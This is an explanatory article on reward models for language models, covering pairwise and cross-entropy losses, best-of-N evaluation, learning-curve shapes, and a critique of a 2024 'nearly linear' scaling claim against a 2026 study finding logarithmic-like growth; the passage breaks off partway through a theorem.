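# Does a reward model keep improving in a straight line as it is trained on more prompts?

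## What is a reward model, and how is its quality measured?

A reward model takes a prompt (the question or instruction given to a language model) and a response, and returns a single number for how good the response is. Developers usually make one from a language model by replacing the part that predicts the next word with a small layer that outputs the score. People can grade thousands of responses but not the millions that training goes through, so the reward model learns from the grades people give and then scores the rest.

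Reward models are best known for their use in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique that became widely known with ChatGPT. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three steps. First, developers train a language model to follow instructions. Next, they collect human judgements of responses and fit a reward model to them. Finally, the language model, now called the policy, writes responses to a stream of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. Developers can also use a reward model without changing the policy, by sampling several responses to a prompt, scoring them all, and showing the user the highest-scoring one. Lambert notes that the "Pro" tiers of chat products often rely on related techniques.

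In both uses, the result depends on how good the reward model's scores are. More training data is the obvious way to try to improve them, and *Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024) reported a "nearly linear" improvement with more training prompts. Whether that can be right depends on what the training data looks like, what "improvement" measures, and what other shape the curve might have.

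### Two ways to train one

Training lowers a loss, a number that measures how badly the model did on an example. Reward models mostly use one of two losses, depending on the kind of label.

Where there is no right answer (a poem, some advice), the label is a comparison. A preference pair consists of one prompt, two responses to it, and a verdict on which is better. To turn verdicts into scores, developers borrow the Bradley-Terry model, a piece of statistics from 1952. It gives each response a hidden strength r and assumes that a judge prefers response i to response j with probability

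P(i beats j) = e^(rᵢ) / (e^(rᵢ) + e^(rⱼ)) = σ(rᵢ − rⱼ)

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The pairwise logistic loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the verdict people actually reached:

loss = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

Here x is the prompt, y⁺ the preferred response, y⁻ the rejected one, and r(x, y) the reward model's score for response y to prompt x. If the two scores are equal, the model gives the preferred response a 0.5 probability of being the better one, and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred response scores 2 points higher, that probability is 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13; if it scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 10 to the score of every response to a prompt does not change it. This training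 therefore does nothing to make a score of 3 on one prompt comparable with a 3 on another.

Maths and programming are easier, because a computer can check the answer. Each solution (the usual word for a response here) gets its own label, with no need for a partner, and the loss is binary cross-entropy:

loss = −[ z log p + (1 − z) log(1 − p) ]

The label z is 1 if the solution is right and 0 if it is wrong, and p is the reward model's probability that it is right, typically the raw score passed through σ. Because z is 0 or 1, one of the two terms is always zero. If p is 0.9, the loss is 0.11 when the solution is right and 2.30 when it is wrong, so confident mistakes produce a large loss. Hou and colleagues trained a single reward model on both kinds of data, using the pairwise loss for preferences and cross-entropy for maths and code.

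An outcome reward model learns from whether the final answer is right, while a process reward model learns from a label on each step of the reasoning. Outcome labels take less work to collect, but they also mark a solution as correct when it reaches the right answer by bad reasoning. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) acknowledged this flaw when it introduced the method.

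### The training set is a grid

A reward model's training data can be seen as a table with m rows and K columns. Each row is a prompt, and each cell in it holds one solution that a language model sampled for that prompt, along with the solution's label. Cobbe and colleagues sampled 100 solutions to each of about 7,500 school maths problems, which makes about 750,000 cells. *Efficient Reasoning on the Edge* (2026) used 97.5% of a set of 7,500 maths questions and 16 solutions to each, or about 117,000 cells.

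Such a table can grow downwards, with new prompts, or sideways, with more solutions to the prompts it already has. "Twice the data" is therefore ambiguous. A grid of 1,000 questions by 40 solutions and a grid of 4,000 questions by 10 solutions both hold 40,000 labelled solutions, but the second covers four times as many questions. The bills differ too. Another column costs some computing time, whereas another row needs a new question and, in maths, a known answer to go with it. (Nor does the number of rows settle how varied they are: ten thousand near-copies of one algebra exercise are still ten thousand prompts.)

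Counting comparisons can make a preference dataset look much larger than it is. Ranking K responses to one prompt yields K(K − 1)/2 pairs. For InstructGPT, its early instruction-following model, OpenAI ranked 4 to 9 responses per prompt, which gave 6 to 36 comparisons for each prompt. Those 36 comparisons reuse the same nine responses, and Lambert describes them as highly correlated.

### Pairwise accuracy and best-of-N

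The simplest test of a reward model is pairwise accuracy, which is how often the model gives the better response a higher score in preference pairs it did not see in training. Random guessing gets 50%. Some benchmarks are harder. Most items in *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) compare one good response with three bad ones, so guessing gets only 25%.

Best-of-N is closer to how people use these models. For each test question, sample N solutions from a policy, let the reward model score them, keep the one with the highest score, and check whether it is right. The best-of-N score is the share of questions on which the kept solution is right. Here is an invented example with five questions and N = 4:

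| Question | Scores of the four samples | Kept solution | Any sample right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 right, 0.4 wrong, 0.6 right, 0.2 wrong | right | yes |
| B | 0.3 right, 0.8 wrong, 0.5 wrong, 0.1 wrong | wrong | yes |
| C | 0.7 wrong, 0.6 wrong, 0.2 wrong, 0.4 wrong | wrong | no |
| D | 0.5 wrong, 0.7 right, 0.6 wrong, 0.1 wrong | right | yes |
| E | 0.8 right, 0.9 right, 0.7 right, 0.3 wrong | right | yes |

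Seven of the 20 samples are right, so picking at random would score 35% on average. The reward model picks a right solution for three of the five questions, so it scores 60%. The samples for question B included a right solution, but the reward model scored a wrong one highest. A better reward model would have picked a right one. No reward model could have helped on question C, because all of its samples were wrong.

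Best-of-N has a ceiling because the kept solution is always one of the N samples, so it can be right only if at least one of them is. The best-of-N score therefore cannot exceed the share of questions with at least one right sample, which is 80% here. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) calls this share "coverage", *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) calls it "Pass@K", and Cobbe and colleagues call it "test@N".

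The policy and the number of samples, N, set the ceiling, and the reward model doesn't affect it. If each sample has an independent chance p of being right, coverage on that question (the chance that at least one sample is right) is 1 − (1 − p)^N, the formula in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026). When p is 10%, coverage is 34% with 4 samples and 99.9% with 64. When p is 1%, it is 4% and 47%. With a larger N, a good reward model can improve accuracy more, but a reward model can also fall further short of the ceiling. In the *Large Language Monkeys* experiments, coverage rose to almost 100%, while every practical method of picking an answer, including reward models, levelled off below coverage before reaching 100 samples.

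How do the two measures relate? For N = 2 one can work it out exactly. Let a be the chance that the reward model ranks a right solution above a wrong one on some question. Both samples are right with probability p², and exactly one is right with probability 2p(1 − p), in which case the reward model finds it with probability a. Subtract p, the success rate of a single sample, and the gain is

p² + 2p(1 − p)a − p = p(1 − p)(2a − 1)

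The gain is positive exactly when a is above one half. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) gives the same condition for the second sample to help. When p is 0.4 and a is 0.7, the gain is 9.6 percentage points.

With many samples, average ranking skill is a weaker guide to results, because a right solution has to outscore every wrong one in the batch. The outcome then depends on the few wrong solutions that the reward model scores highest. In the table above, the reward model orders 11 of the 13 right-wrong pairs correctly, or 85%, but still picks a wrong solution to question B. Yano and colleagues show that if the scores follow bell curves, and those of wrong solutions are more spread out than those of right ones, the accuracy of the selected solutions can rise at first and then fall towards zero as N grows.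 Cobbe and colleagues saw mild over-optimisation, with results improving up to 400 samples and then declining.

In practice, pairwise-style accuracy is still a decent guide to best-of-N performance. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models with best-of-16 on seven tasks and found a correlation of 0.87 between the results and the models' benchmark scores. But best-of-4 and best-of-64 scores for the same reward model have different ceilings, so plotting them against the number of training prompts may produce differently shaped curves.

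### Four shapes a learning curve can take

A learning curve plots performance on unseen examples against the amount of training data. Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, define it as average performance over many training sets of each size, since any single set may give unusually good or bad results by chance. For reward models, the horizontal axis could be either dimension of the grid; here it is m, the number of prompts, with K fixed.

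Suppose a reward model scores 60% after training on 1,000 prompts and 62% after 2,000. The scores we predict for the next doublings depend on the shape we assume for the curve relating score to number of prompts. In the formulas below, S is the score, and a, b, c, L and α are constants fitted to the data, with b, c and α positive.

| Shape | Formula | Gain from the next doubling | 4,000 prompts | 8,000 | 16,000 |
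|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | S = a + b·m | twice the last gain | 66% | 74% | 90% |
| Logarithmic | S = a + b·log₂ m | the same as the last gain | 64% | 66% | 68% |
| Power law towards a limit L | S = L − c·m^(−α) | the last gain times 2^(−α) | 63.4% | 64.4% | 65.1% |
| Flat | S = a | none | 62% | 62% | 62% |

The power-law row uses α = 0.5, which puts the limit at 66.8%, and in the flat row progress stops at 2,000 prompts. All four rows match up to 2,000 prompts, but by 16,000 they are up to 28 points apart. Which row applies therefore matters to a developer deciding whether to pay for 14,000 more prompts.

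The score can't rise in a straight line indefinitely because it has a ceiling. At 32,000 prompts, the linear formula predicts a score of 122%. If coverage is 80%, the line reaches the ceiling at 11,000 prompts, so the linear formula can describe the curve only up to that point at most. The logarithmic formula also exceeds the ceiling eventually, but so slowly that it hardly matters. Going from 62% to 80% takes nine more doublings, to about a million prompts.

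Theory gives some reason to expect diminishing returns. Novikov (2026), in *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems*, derives the shape of a learning curve from how often different situations occur. If all are equally common, the learner approaches its limit exponentially. If a few are common and many are rare, it learns the common ones early but takes much longer to encounter each of the others, which produces a power law. His basic model leaves out generalisation from one situation to another, which is most of what one wants from a reward model, so it is more useful as an intuition than as a forecast. Viering and Loog reviewed the empirical record and found good evidence for both power laws and exponentials, but no shape that fits every case. In some of the curves they review, performance gets worse with more data.

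A power law can be hard to distinguish from a logarithm. With α = 0.1 instead of 0.5, the power law in the example predicts 63.9%, 65.6% and 67.2%, each within a percentage point of the logarithmic row. A straight line is easier to identify because each doubling of the data adds twice the gain of the previous one.

Checking the horizontal axis makes it easier to tell whether a straight line on a plot means linear improvement. Experimenters often train on an eighth, a quarter, a half and all of their data, and space those four points evenly. The axis is then logarithmic, because each step to the right doubles the number of prompts. If m is the number of prompts, S is the score and u = log₂ m is the position along the axis, the logarithmic curve becomes S = a + b·u, which is a straight line. The linear curve becomes S = a + b·2^u, which bends upwards. In the example, scores of 60, 62, 64 and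 66% at 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 prompts would lie on a straight line on that plot, even though the first 2-point gain took 1,000 more prompts and the last took 4,000.

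## What did the original experiment find, and can it show a straight line?

The "nearly linear" claim comes from one experiment, which takes up two paragraphs and half a figure in a paper mostly about other things. Hou and colleagues, at Tsinghua University and the Chinese company Zhipu AI, posted the paper in December 2024. A personal publications page lists it under ICLR 2025, a large machine learning conference, but the paper has no conference header, so it is safer to treat it as a preprint.

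The experiment covers only maths. Its questions come from MATH, a set of 12,500 competition problems whose answers a computer can check. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2024) moved 4,500 of the 5,000 official test problems into their training set to reduce overfitting. This brought the training set to 12,000 problems and left 500 for testing, now called MATH-500. Hou and colleagues reused this split, though they count 11,000 training questions and don't explain the difference. They sampled their own solutions and trained outcome reward models, without using the human labels on individual steps that Lightman and colleagues had collected.

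They trained these reward models in two series. The solutions arm always uses all 11,000 questions, with 5, 10, 20 or 40 solutions to each. The questions arm always uses 40 solutions per question, and the number of questions grows from one eighth of the set to all of it. Hou and colleagues name only the two ends of that range, but a quarter and a half are the obvious steps in between, because they give both arms the same four budgets:

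| Labelled solutions | Solutions arm | Questions arm |
|---|---|---|
| 55,000 | 11,000 questions × 5 | 1,375 questions × 40 |
| 110,000 | 11,000 questions × 10 | 2,750 questions × 40 |
| 220,000 | 11,000 questions × 20 | 5,500 questions × 40 |
| 440,000 | 11,000 questions × 40 | 11,000 questions × 40 |

The original experiment tested a reward model by measuring its best-of-4 and best-of-64 scores on MATH-500, using solutions written by GLM4-9B-chat, a chat model with 9 billion parameters. The sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are, was presumably 0.9, the value used for the best-of-N results in the paper's appendix.

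Hou and colleagues report that reward models improved with more questions and with more solutions. At the same number of labelled solutions, models trained on more questions consistently beat those trained on more solutions per question, and by a wider margin at best-of-64 than at best-of-4. With the number of solutions per question fixed, they write, the improvement from adding questions "appears nearly linear". They take this to suggest "a robust and scalable benefit" from a larger set of prompts, and they advise developers to collect diverse prompts first and multiple responses second, especially when resources are limited.

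Hou and colleagues don't give the scores or the size of the total gain in the text. They also don't specify whether "nearly linear" describes the best-of-4 scores, the best-of-64 scores or both. Neither the abstract nor the conclusion repeats the claim, so it is less prominent in the paper than its later use might suggest.

Advice about how "diverse" the questions should be also goes beyond the experiment, which varied the number of questions, all from one collection. It didn't compare, say, 5,000 varied questions with 5,000 similar ones.

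### Why the gap is wider at best-of-64

Any real difference between two reward models should look bigger with 64 samples than with 4. A useful reward model lands somewhere between the accuracy of a random pick and coverage, and only coverage rises with N. Take again the questions on which each sample has a 10% chance of being right, where coverage is 34% with 4 samples and 99.9% with 64. Suppose a weak reward model gets a quarter of the way from the random pick to coverage, and a better one gets halfway. With 4 samples they score about 16% and 22%. With 64 samples they score about 32% and 55%. (Real reward models don't stay at a fixed fraction as N grows, and a bad one can do worse than random, but there is more room for a difference to show.)

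So the best-of-64 result is roughly what one would expect given the best-of-4 result. Their agreement is reassuring, but both come from the same reward models and the same 500 test questions, so they shouldn't count as two separate confirmations.

### The two arms end at the same point

The last row of the budget table is the same in both columns because both arms finish with the same training set, 11,000 questions with 40 solutions each. The steep climb of the questions arm and the advantage of having more questions are therefore largely the same observation.

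To see why, write S(m × K) for the score of a reward model trained on m questions with K solutions each. The advantage of more questions at the smallest budget is

G = S(11,000 × 5) − S(1,375 × 40)

and the total rise of the questions arm is

S(11,000 × 40) − S(1,375 × 40) = [S(11,000 × 40) − S(11,000 × 5)] + G

The part in square brackets is the total rise of the solutions arm, so the questions arm rises by exactly G more, whatever the scores are. With invented scores of 55% for the full set, 53% for the 11,000 × 5 set and 50% for the 1,375 × 40 set, the solutions arm rises by 2 points and the questions arm by 5. The 3-point difference is G, the gap at 55,000 labelled solutions.

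The steeper slope follows from the result that 11,000 × 5 beats 1,375 × 40, so the win at equal budgets and the steeper curve don't count as separate evidence that prompts matter. That relationship also doesn't determine the shape of the curve. The questions arm starts low and ends high, but in between it could climb early, late or evenly.

The arms differ at three budgets, assuming the steps in the table. If the split of labelled solutions between questions and columns made no difference, and each comparison were a coin toss, the arm with more questions would still come out ahead at all three budgets one time in eight. So "consistently" is weak evidence of a gap by itself. The sizes of the gaps would be much more informative.

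"Equal budgets" here means equal numbers of labelled solutions, not equal amounts of money. Suppose writing a new question with a known answer costs as much as sampling and labelling ten solutions. If each solution costs one unit, the 11,000 × 5 set costs 165,000 units and the 1,375 × 40 set costs 68,750. For 165,000 units a developer could instead have 110 solutions to each of the 1,375 questions, and Hou and colleagues didn't test whether 11,000 × 5 beats that. Their questions were free because MATH already existed, so a developer with limited resources who has to pay for questions can't apply the advice directly.

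### Linear in what?

A nearly straight plot means linear growth if the axis spaces the number of questions evenly, but logarithmic growth if it gives each doubling the same width. Neither the text nor the caption gives the spacing, so either is possible. Logarithmic growth is a much more modest claim, since it would mean that going from 5,500 to 11,000 questions helped only about as much as going from 1,375 to 2,750.

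The axis may be logarithmic. The solutions arm doubles at every step, and the questions arm starts at one eighth, which suggests that it doubles too. Doublings are often plotted on a logarithmic axis. Wolfe also notes in *RL Scaling Laws for LLMs* that most papers on language model scaling plot their results on a logarithmic scale, where a power law becomes a straight line.

The closest precedent is in the paper that supplied the questions. Lightman and colleagues trained small reward models on between 1 and 200 solutions per problem and plotted their best-of-500 scores against that number on a logarithmic axis. They fitted straight lines and compared the slopes to estimate that active learning was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as labelling solutions at random. Active learning here mostly meant labelling wrong solutions that an earlier reward model had scored highly.

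However, "nearly linear", followed by "scalable", reads most naturally as a claim that each added question brings an equal gain. The doubling design still makes the logarithmic reading somewhat more likely, but that is a guess about how researchers usually plot such results, and it would be unwise to base a decision about buying data on it.

To see how much a straight line and a logarithm can differ, suppose the score rises from 50% with one eighth of the questions to 55% with all of them. Between those endpoints, a straight line rises by 5/7 of a percentage point for each extra eighth of the set, while a logarithm rises by 5/3 percentage points for each of the three doublings. The last column gives the difference between them as a number of MATH-500 questions.

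| Training questions | Straight line | Logarithm | Difference in points | Difference in test questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,375 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0 | 0 |
| 2,750 | 50.7% | 51.7% | 1.0 | 5 |
| 5,500 | 52.1% | 53.3% | 1.2 | 6 |
| 11,000 | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0 | 0 |
| 22,000 | 60.7% | 56.7% | 4.0 | 20 |
| 44,000 | 72.1% | 58.3% | 13.8 | 69 |

The first four rows cover the range of the experiment, where the curves are hard to tell apart. They separate in the last two rows, where Hou and colleagues have no data. Doubling the training set to 22,000 questions would add 5.7 points if the straight line holds and 1.7 if the logarithmic curve does. On the straight line, each additional point takes about 1,900 more questions at any size of training set. On the logarithmic curve, going from 50% to 51% takes about 700 more questions, and going from 55% to 56% takes about 5,700.

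All the differences grow in proportion to the assumed gain. If the true gain from one eighth of the set to the full set was 10 points, the curves would be 1.9 and 2.4 points apart at the two middle sizes, and doubling the full set would add 11.4 points on one curve or 3.3 on the other.

The row for 22,000 questions has a further problem. MATH has 12,500 problems, and 500 of them are the test. The training set of 11,000 or 12,000 uses nearly all the rest, so another 11,000 questions would have to come from outside MATH. They may be easier, harder, or about different things. Even if the score had risen in a perfect line up to 11,000, the next 11,000 questions would be of a different sort from the ones that produced the line.

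### Six questions out of 500

At the middle sizes, the line and the logarithm differ by five or six test questions. Whether the experiment could have told them apart depends on how much the scores vary by chance.

One source of luck is the choice of test questions. Treat the 500 as a random sample from a much larger supply of similar problems. If the true success rate is p, the standard error of the measured rate (the typical size of its chance error) is

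√( p(1 − p) / 500 )

When p is 50%, the standard error is 2.2 percentage points, so a measured score of 50% is consistent with true rates from roughly 46% to 54%. At 70%, the standard error is still 2.0 points. A rate near 50% is realistic here because the fine-tuned 9-billion-parameter model that Hou and colleagues used elsewhere in the paper got 48.2% on MATH with one answer per question.

This makes the situation look worse than it is, though, because every reward model faces the same 500 questions. If those happen to be hard ones, all the scores drop together and the shape of the curve survives. What matters for the shape is the error in the differences between scores, and a paired comparison, which looks at the two reward models question by question, gives a smaller one. Here is an invented case:

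| | Reward model B picks a right solution | B picks a wrong solution |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model A picks a right solution | 220 | 30 |
| A picks a wrong solution | 20 | 230 |

A scores 250 out of 500, or 50%, and B scores 240, or 48%. On 450 questions they do equally well, and those questions contribute nothing to the difference. Only the other 50 matter. If d is the share of questions on which exactly one of the two succeeds and D is the difference between their scores, the standard error of the difference is

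√( (d − D²) / 500 )

With d at 10% and D at 2%, that is 1.4 points. If A and B had each been tested on a separate set of 500 questions, it would be 3.2 points.

Two reward models would plausibly agree on most questions, because nearly every sample is right on easy questions and none is on very hard ones, so the choice hardly matters. But if GLM4-9B-chat wrote new solutions for each test, instead of both reward models choosing from the same stored ones, differences between the samples would cause some disagreements and the error would be larger. Hou and colleagues don't report which they did.

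The figure of 1.4 points corresponds to an independent error of about 1 point in each score. Suppose someone fits both a straight line and a logarithm to four scores with errors of that size, using least squares, and keeps whichever fits better. If the true gain is 5 points, they will pick the right shape about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. If the true gain is 10 points, that rises to about 86%. Judging four scores to be "nearly linear" by looking at them therefore gives some information about the shape, but not much.

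With all 5,000 official MATH test problems, the errors would be about a third as large, and the 70% would rise to about 95%. But Hou and colleagues used a split that put 4,500 of those problems in the training set, which extended the questions arm but left only 500 problems for testing its shape.

The errors above don't include randomness in training. Two reward models trained on the same data with different random seeds will differ, because the seed sets things like the order of the examples. Repeating each training run with several seeds shows how large this effect is, and averaging the repeats reduces it. Lightman and colleagues used three seeds for their small-scale plots and showed the mean and standard deviation. Hou and colleagues report neither seeds nor error bars. Presumably they trained one reward model per point, in which case the real errors are larger than the ones above and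 70% is optimistic.

The plot by Lightman and colleagues also shows why extending a fitted line is risky. Their reward model with the most active-learning data, 200 solutions per problem, fell slightly below an otherwise straight-looking trend, and this last point matters most to anyone planning to add more data. They suspect that 200 was too large a share of the 1,000 solutions they were choosing from, so the selection lacked diversity.

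### How robust is "robust"?

A "robust" benefit should survive a change of conditions, but the experiment holds almost every condition fixed. The amount of training probably did change, though this is unclear.

If the reward model goes through the data once, a training set eight times as large normally means eight times as many training steps. At an assumed 128 labelled solutions per step, 55,000 solutions take about 430 steps and 440,000 take about 3,400. Part of the rise in the questions arm could therefore come from longer training rather than new questions. Giving every reward model the same number of steps would avoid this, but the one with 1,375 questions would then go through its data eight times and might start to memorise it. Hou and colleagues don't report which approach they used.

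This matters less for the comparison between the arms. The 11,000 × 5 and 1,375 × 40 sets are the same size, so if both arms followed the same recipe, both reward models had the same amount of training. The gap G is therefore cleaner evidence than the slope, but the claim of linearity is about the slope.

It would also help to know how the questions for the smaller sets were chosen. A random eighth of MATH would have a mix of subjects. The first eighth of a file sorted by subject might be all algebra, so the questions arm would add whole topics as it grew, and the curve would depend on their order. Even with random selection, a single draw of 1,375 questions can happen to be better or worse for training than a typical draw, and its result sets one end of the line.

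The experiment covered only one task and one size of reward model. The section doesn't give that size, though the paper's default is GLM4-9B. The paper does include larger reward models and tests in coding and science, but the number of training questions stays the same in those experiments. The policy that writes the test solutions, GLM4-9B-chat, also wrote some of the solutions used in the paper's reward model training, so the reward models may have been judging a familiar style of answer.

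The test set is perhaps the most important of these. MATH-500 comes from the same collection as the training questions, and most of the other official test problems are in the training set. A reward model that learns patterns specific to MATH, such as its favoured topics and the mistakes its problems tend to produce, will do better on MATH-500 without necessarily getting better at judging mathematics in general. Training on more MATH questions teaches the model more of these patterns, so part of the benefit could be specific to MATH, and this test can't separate that part from the rest.

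Lightman and colleagues have some evidence that this is a real concern. They took their large outcome reward model, which they had built from GPT-4 and trained on 100 solutions per MATH problem, and compared it with majority voting, which needs no reward model and simply takes the most common final answer. On MATH-500 the reward model won, with 72.4% against 69.6%. On recent Advanced Placement exams, which American pupils take at the end of secondary school, it lost:

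| Test | Outcome reward model | Majority voting | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 68.9% | 80.0% | 45 |
| AP Chemistry | 68.9% | 71.7% | 60 |
| AP Physics | 77.8% | 82.2% | 45 |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 49.1% | 32.8% | 84 |

The AMC papers are school maths competitions, and MATH is a collection of competition problems, so it makes sense that the reward model did best there. The other tests are small, and the difference comes to only two questions in physics and five in calculus. But calculus is also maths, and the reward model fell 11 points behind majority voting there after beating it on MATH-500. A gain measured on MATH-500 may therefore not transfer in full to other maths, let alone to essays or advice.

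The benefit may hold under all of these changes, and none of this suggests that it is fragile. But the evidence that it is "robust" comes from one series of reward models, on one subject, scored on one test from the same source.

### A longer range would have settled more

The shape is hard to see mainly because the questions arm covers only a factor of eight, or three doublings. Over that range, the largest gap between a logarithmic curve and a straight line joining its endpoints is about a quarter of the total gain. Over six doublings, the largest gap is 43% of the total gain, and the total gain is usually larger too.

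Training on a sixteenth, a thirty-second and a sixty-fourth of the set would add more doublings to the curve without requiring more questions. In the example above, the straight line predicts a score of 49.4% with a sixty-fourth of the set, or 172 training questions. That is hardly worse than with 1,375, because on a straight line 1,200 questions add only about 0.6 points anywhere in the range. The logarithm predicts 45%, because it loses 1.7 points at each halving. The two predictions differ by 22 test questions, compared with at most six in the original range.

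With all seven sizes and the same one-point errors, the better-fitting curve would be the correct one about 90% of the time if the true relationship is a line, and 98% of the time if it is logarithmic. The extra runs would also need little data. At 40 solutions each, 172 questions make 6,880 labelled solutions, about 1.6% of the full set, so one could repeat the run many times with different questions and seeds. Repeats would be necessary because a reward model trained on only 172 questions depends heavily on which ones they were. A direct test from September 2026 did use a wider range of prompts, and its results go against a straight line.

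## What shape appears over a wider range of prompts?

In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) grew a training set from 2 prompts to 1,000. That is nearly nine doublings, compared with three in the 2024 experiment. Every prompt came with 300 comparisons, so the sets ranged from 600 to 300,000 comparisons.

The 300,000 judgements came from a gold reward model, a large fixed reward model used in place of human judges to define what counts as good. The gold model was Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, which has 70 billion parameters. The reward models under study, called proxies, were much smaller Qwen3 base models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters (0.6B, 1.7B and 4B).

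The prompts are opening messages from a public collection of chats. About a third concern coding, 8% maths and 7% creative writing, while more than half have no topic label. A chat model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, wrote 600 responses to each prompt, and Aouad and colleagues split each prompt's responses into 300 non-overlapping pairs. In each pair, the response with the higher gold score wins.

The test uses 128 other prompts with 8,192 responses each. The proxy picks the best of N responses, and the gold model scores the pick. The gain is that score minus the score of an average response, in standard deviations of the gold score. Over-optimisation can lower the gain at large N, so the experimenters tried many values of N up to 8,192 and recorded the highest average gain for each training set. This peak measures the gain a proxy can give when the best N is known.

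### Four curves through ten points

The results for the 0.6B proxy come from ten training sets whose sizes are evenly spaced in √log M, where M is the number of comparisons. Aouad and colleagues fitted four curves of the form a + b·f(M) to these results, where a and b are free constants. They judged each fit by R², the share of the variation in the results that the curve accounts for, which is 1 for a perfect fit. The R² values in the table below are theirs. The other columns, calculated from the formulas, show the share of the total gain from 2 to 1,000 prompts that each curve implies at other sizes.

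| f(M) | R² | 16 prompts | 128 prompts | 1,000 prompts | 2,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| √log M | 0.992 | 37% | 70% | 100% | 109% |
| log M | 0.990 | 33% | 67% | 100% | 111% |
| √M | 0.803 | 9% | 33% | 100% | 143% |
| M (straight line) | 0.571 | 1% | 13% | 100% | 200% |

The straight line's R² of 0.571 is about what one would expect if √log M were the right shape, so it doesn't count as partial success for the line. Any two rising curves are correlated. If the ten results lay exactly on the √log M curve, a straight line through them would still have an R² of 0.60.

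The same check shows how similar the curves in the top two rows are. If the results followed √log M exactly, a plain logarithm would still fit them with an R² of 0.998. Ten slightly noisy points can't reliably separate curves that similar. In a paired test of the prediction errors, the p-value for √log M against log M was 1.000 after correction for multiple tests, while against the straight line it was about 10⁻²⁰. For the smallest proxy, then, the experiment rules out linear growth but doesn't settle whether the curve is a logarithm or the square root of one.

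### Larger proxies, noisier labels

With larger proxies, the square root fits slightly better. Its R² is 0.989 for the 1.7B proxy and 0.972 for the 4B proxy, and both fits are better than the plain logarithm's (p < 0.05).

Aouad and colleagues tried a second way of selecting responses, exponential tilting. It gives each response a probability proportional to e^(βr), where r is the proxy's score, instead of always keeping the top-scoring one. A larger β concentrates the choice on high scores. This is an idealised version of reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the original policy. The results barely change. For the 4B proxy under tilting, √log M has an R² of 0.970 and log M has 0.963.

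The 4B proxy's curve may bend even more sharply than √log M. Under tilting, the R² of the straight-line fit drops from 0.564 with the 0.6B proxy to 0.476 with the 4B proxy, and the R² of the √M fit drops from 0.795 to 0.721. If the 4B results followed √log M, these values should be near 0.60 and 0.82. The likely reason for the sharper bend is that a larger proxy learns more from the first few prompts and has less left to gain from the rest.

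√log M fits best of the four candidates, but the comparison lacks a curve that levels off. The obvious fifth candidate is a power law that approaches a limit. Over this range, such a power law with α around 0.05 is nearly identical to √log M, and one with a larger α would bend more, as the 4B curve seems to.

To test the effect of bad labels, the experimenters drew each label at random with the Bradley-Terry probability instead of always preferring the response with the higher gold score. This changed 33.6% of the 300,000 labels, though this kind of noise mostly affects pairs in which the two responses are about equally good. The fits for √log M got a little worse, with R² between 0.947 and 0.963. The range of 97% to 99% in the paper's abstract excludes these runs. For the 0.6B proxy, log M now fits slightly better than √log M, with an R² of 0.954 against 0.951 under best-of-N. The R² of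 the straight line stays between 0.50 and 0.54. The experimenters did no noisy run with the 4B proxy.

### What the next doubling is worth

On the √log M curve, going from 2 prompts to 4 brings about 13% of the total gain. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 would add about 9% of that total, but it takes 1,000 new prompts instead of two. On a straight line, that second doubling would add another 100%. Increasing the total gain by half would take about 500 more prompts on the straight line and about 48,000 more on the √log M curve, if the curve holds that far out.

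How does this fit with the "nearly linear" result of 2024? The stretch here that matches its range is the last eightfold one, from 125 prompts to 1,000. The √log M curve divides the gain over that stretch among its three doublings like this:

| Doubling | √log M | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 125 to 250 prompts | 34% | 14% |
| 250 to 500 | 33% | 29% |
| 500 to 1,000 | 32% | 57% |

On a logarithmic axis, the √log M curve departs from a straight line by only about 1% of the gain over the stretch. If a reward model's accuracy rose by 5 points over such a stretch, the difference would be 0.05 points, or a quarter of one question in a test of 500. If their figure has a logarithmic axis, Hou and colleagues could have seen this curve and called it nearly linear.

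If Hou and colleagues' axis spaces the questions evenly, the two results conflict. The conflict may be small, because with a 5-point gain it amounts to five or six test questions at each of the two middle sizes. The measures also differ. Hou and colleagues counted correct answers to maths questions, which has a ceiling, while the 2026 experiment averaged a gold score over mostly non-mathematical chat prompts. A curve could bend on one measure and stay straighter on the other for a while. But the widest direct test so far found nothing close to equal gains per added prompt, so claiming them now requires separate evidence.

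### Why the best of many draws pays less and less

Aouad and colleagues didn't pick √log M because it happened to fit. It comes from a theorem about a simplified version of the problem.

Imagine a large stock of possible responses. Each has a gold reward drawn independently from a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A prompt makes each response in the stock a possible answer with probability p. Someone compares M pairs of responses and records the winners. A policy then sees these verdicts and a prompt, and chooses one of the possible answers. Its gain is the average gold reward of its choices minus μ, which is what a policy that ignored the verdicts would get. The theorem puts a limit on the gain:

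gain ≤ σ √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

K is the divergence budget, which limits how far the policy may move from its starting point. It is unrelated to the K columns of the training grid. The budget is measured in KL divergence, which is the average, over the new policy's responses, of the logarithm of how much more likely each response has become. For best-of-N the usual formula is log N − (N − 1)/N, which is 0.2 for N = 2, 3.2 for N = 64 and 8.0 for N = 8,192.

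The bound has two halves. The one about data goes as follows.

1. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. The verdicts contain no information about any other response, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average.
2. Of these 2M responses, about 2pM are possible answers to the prompt.
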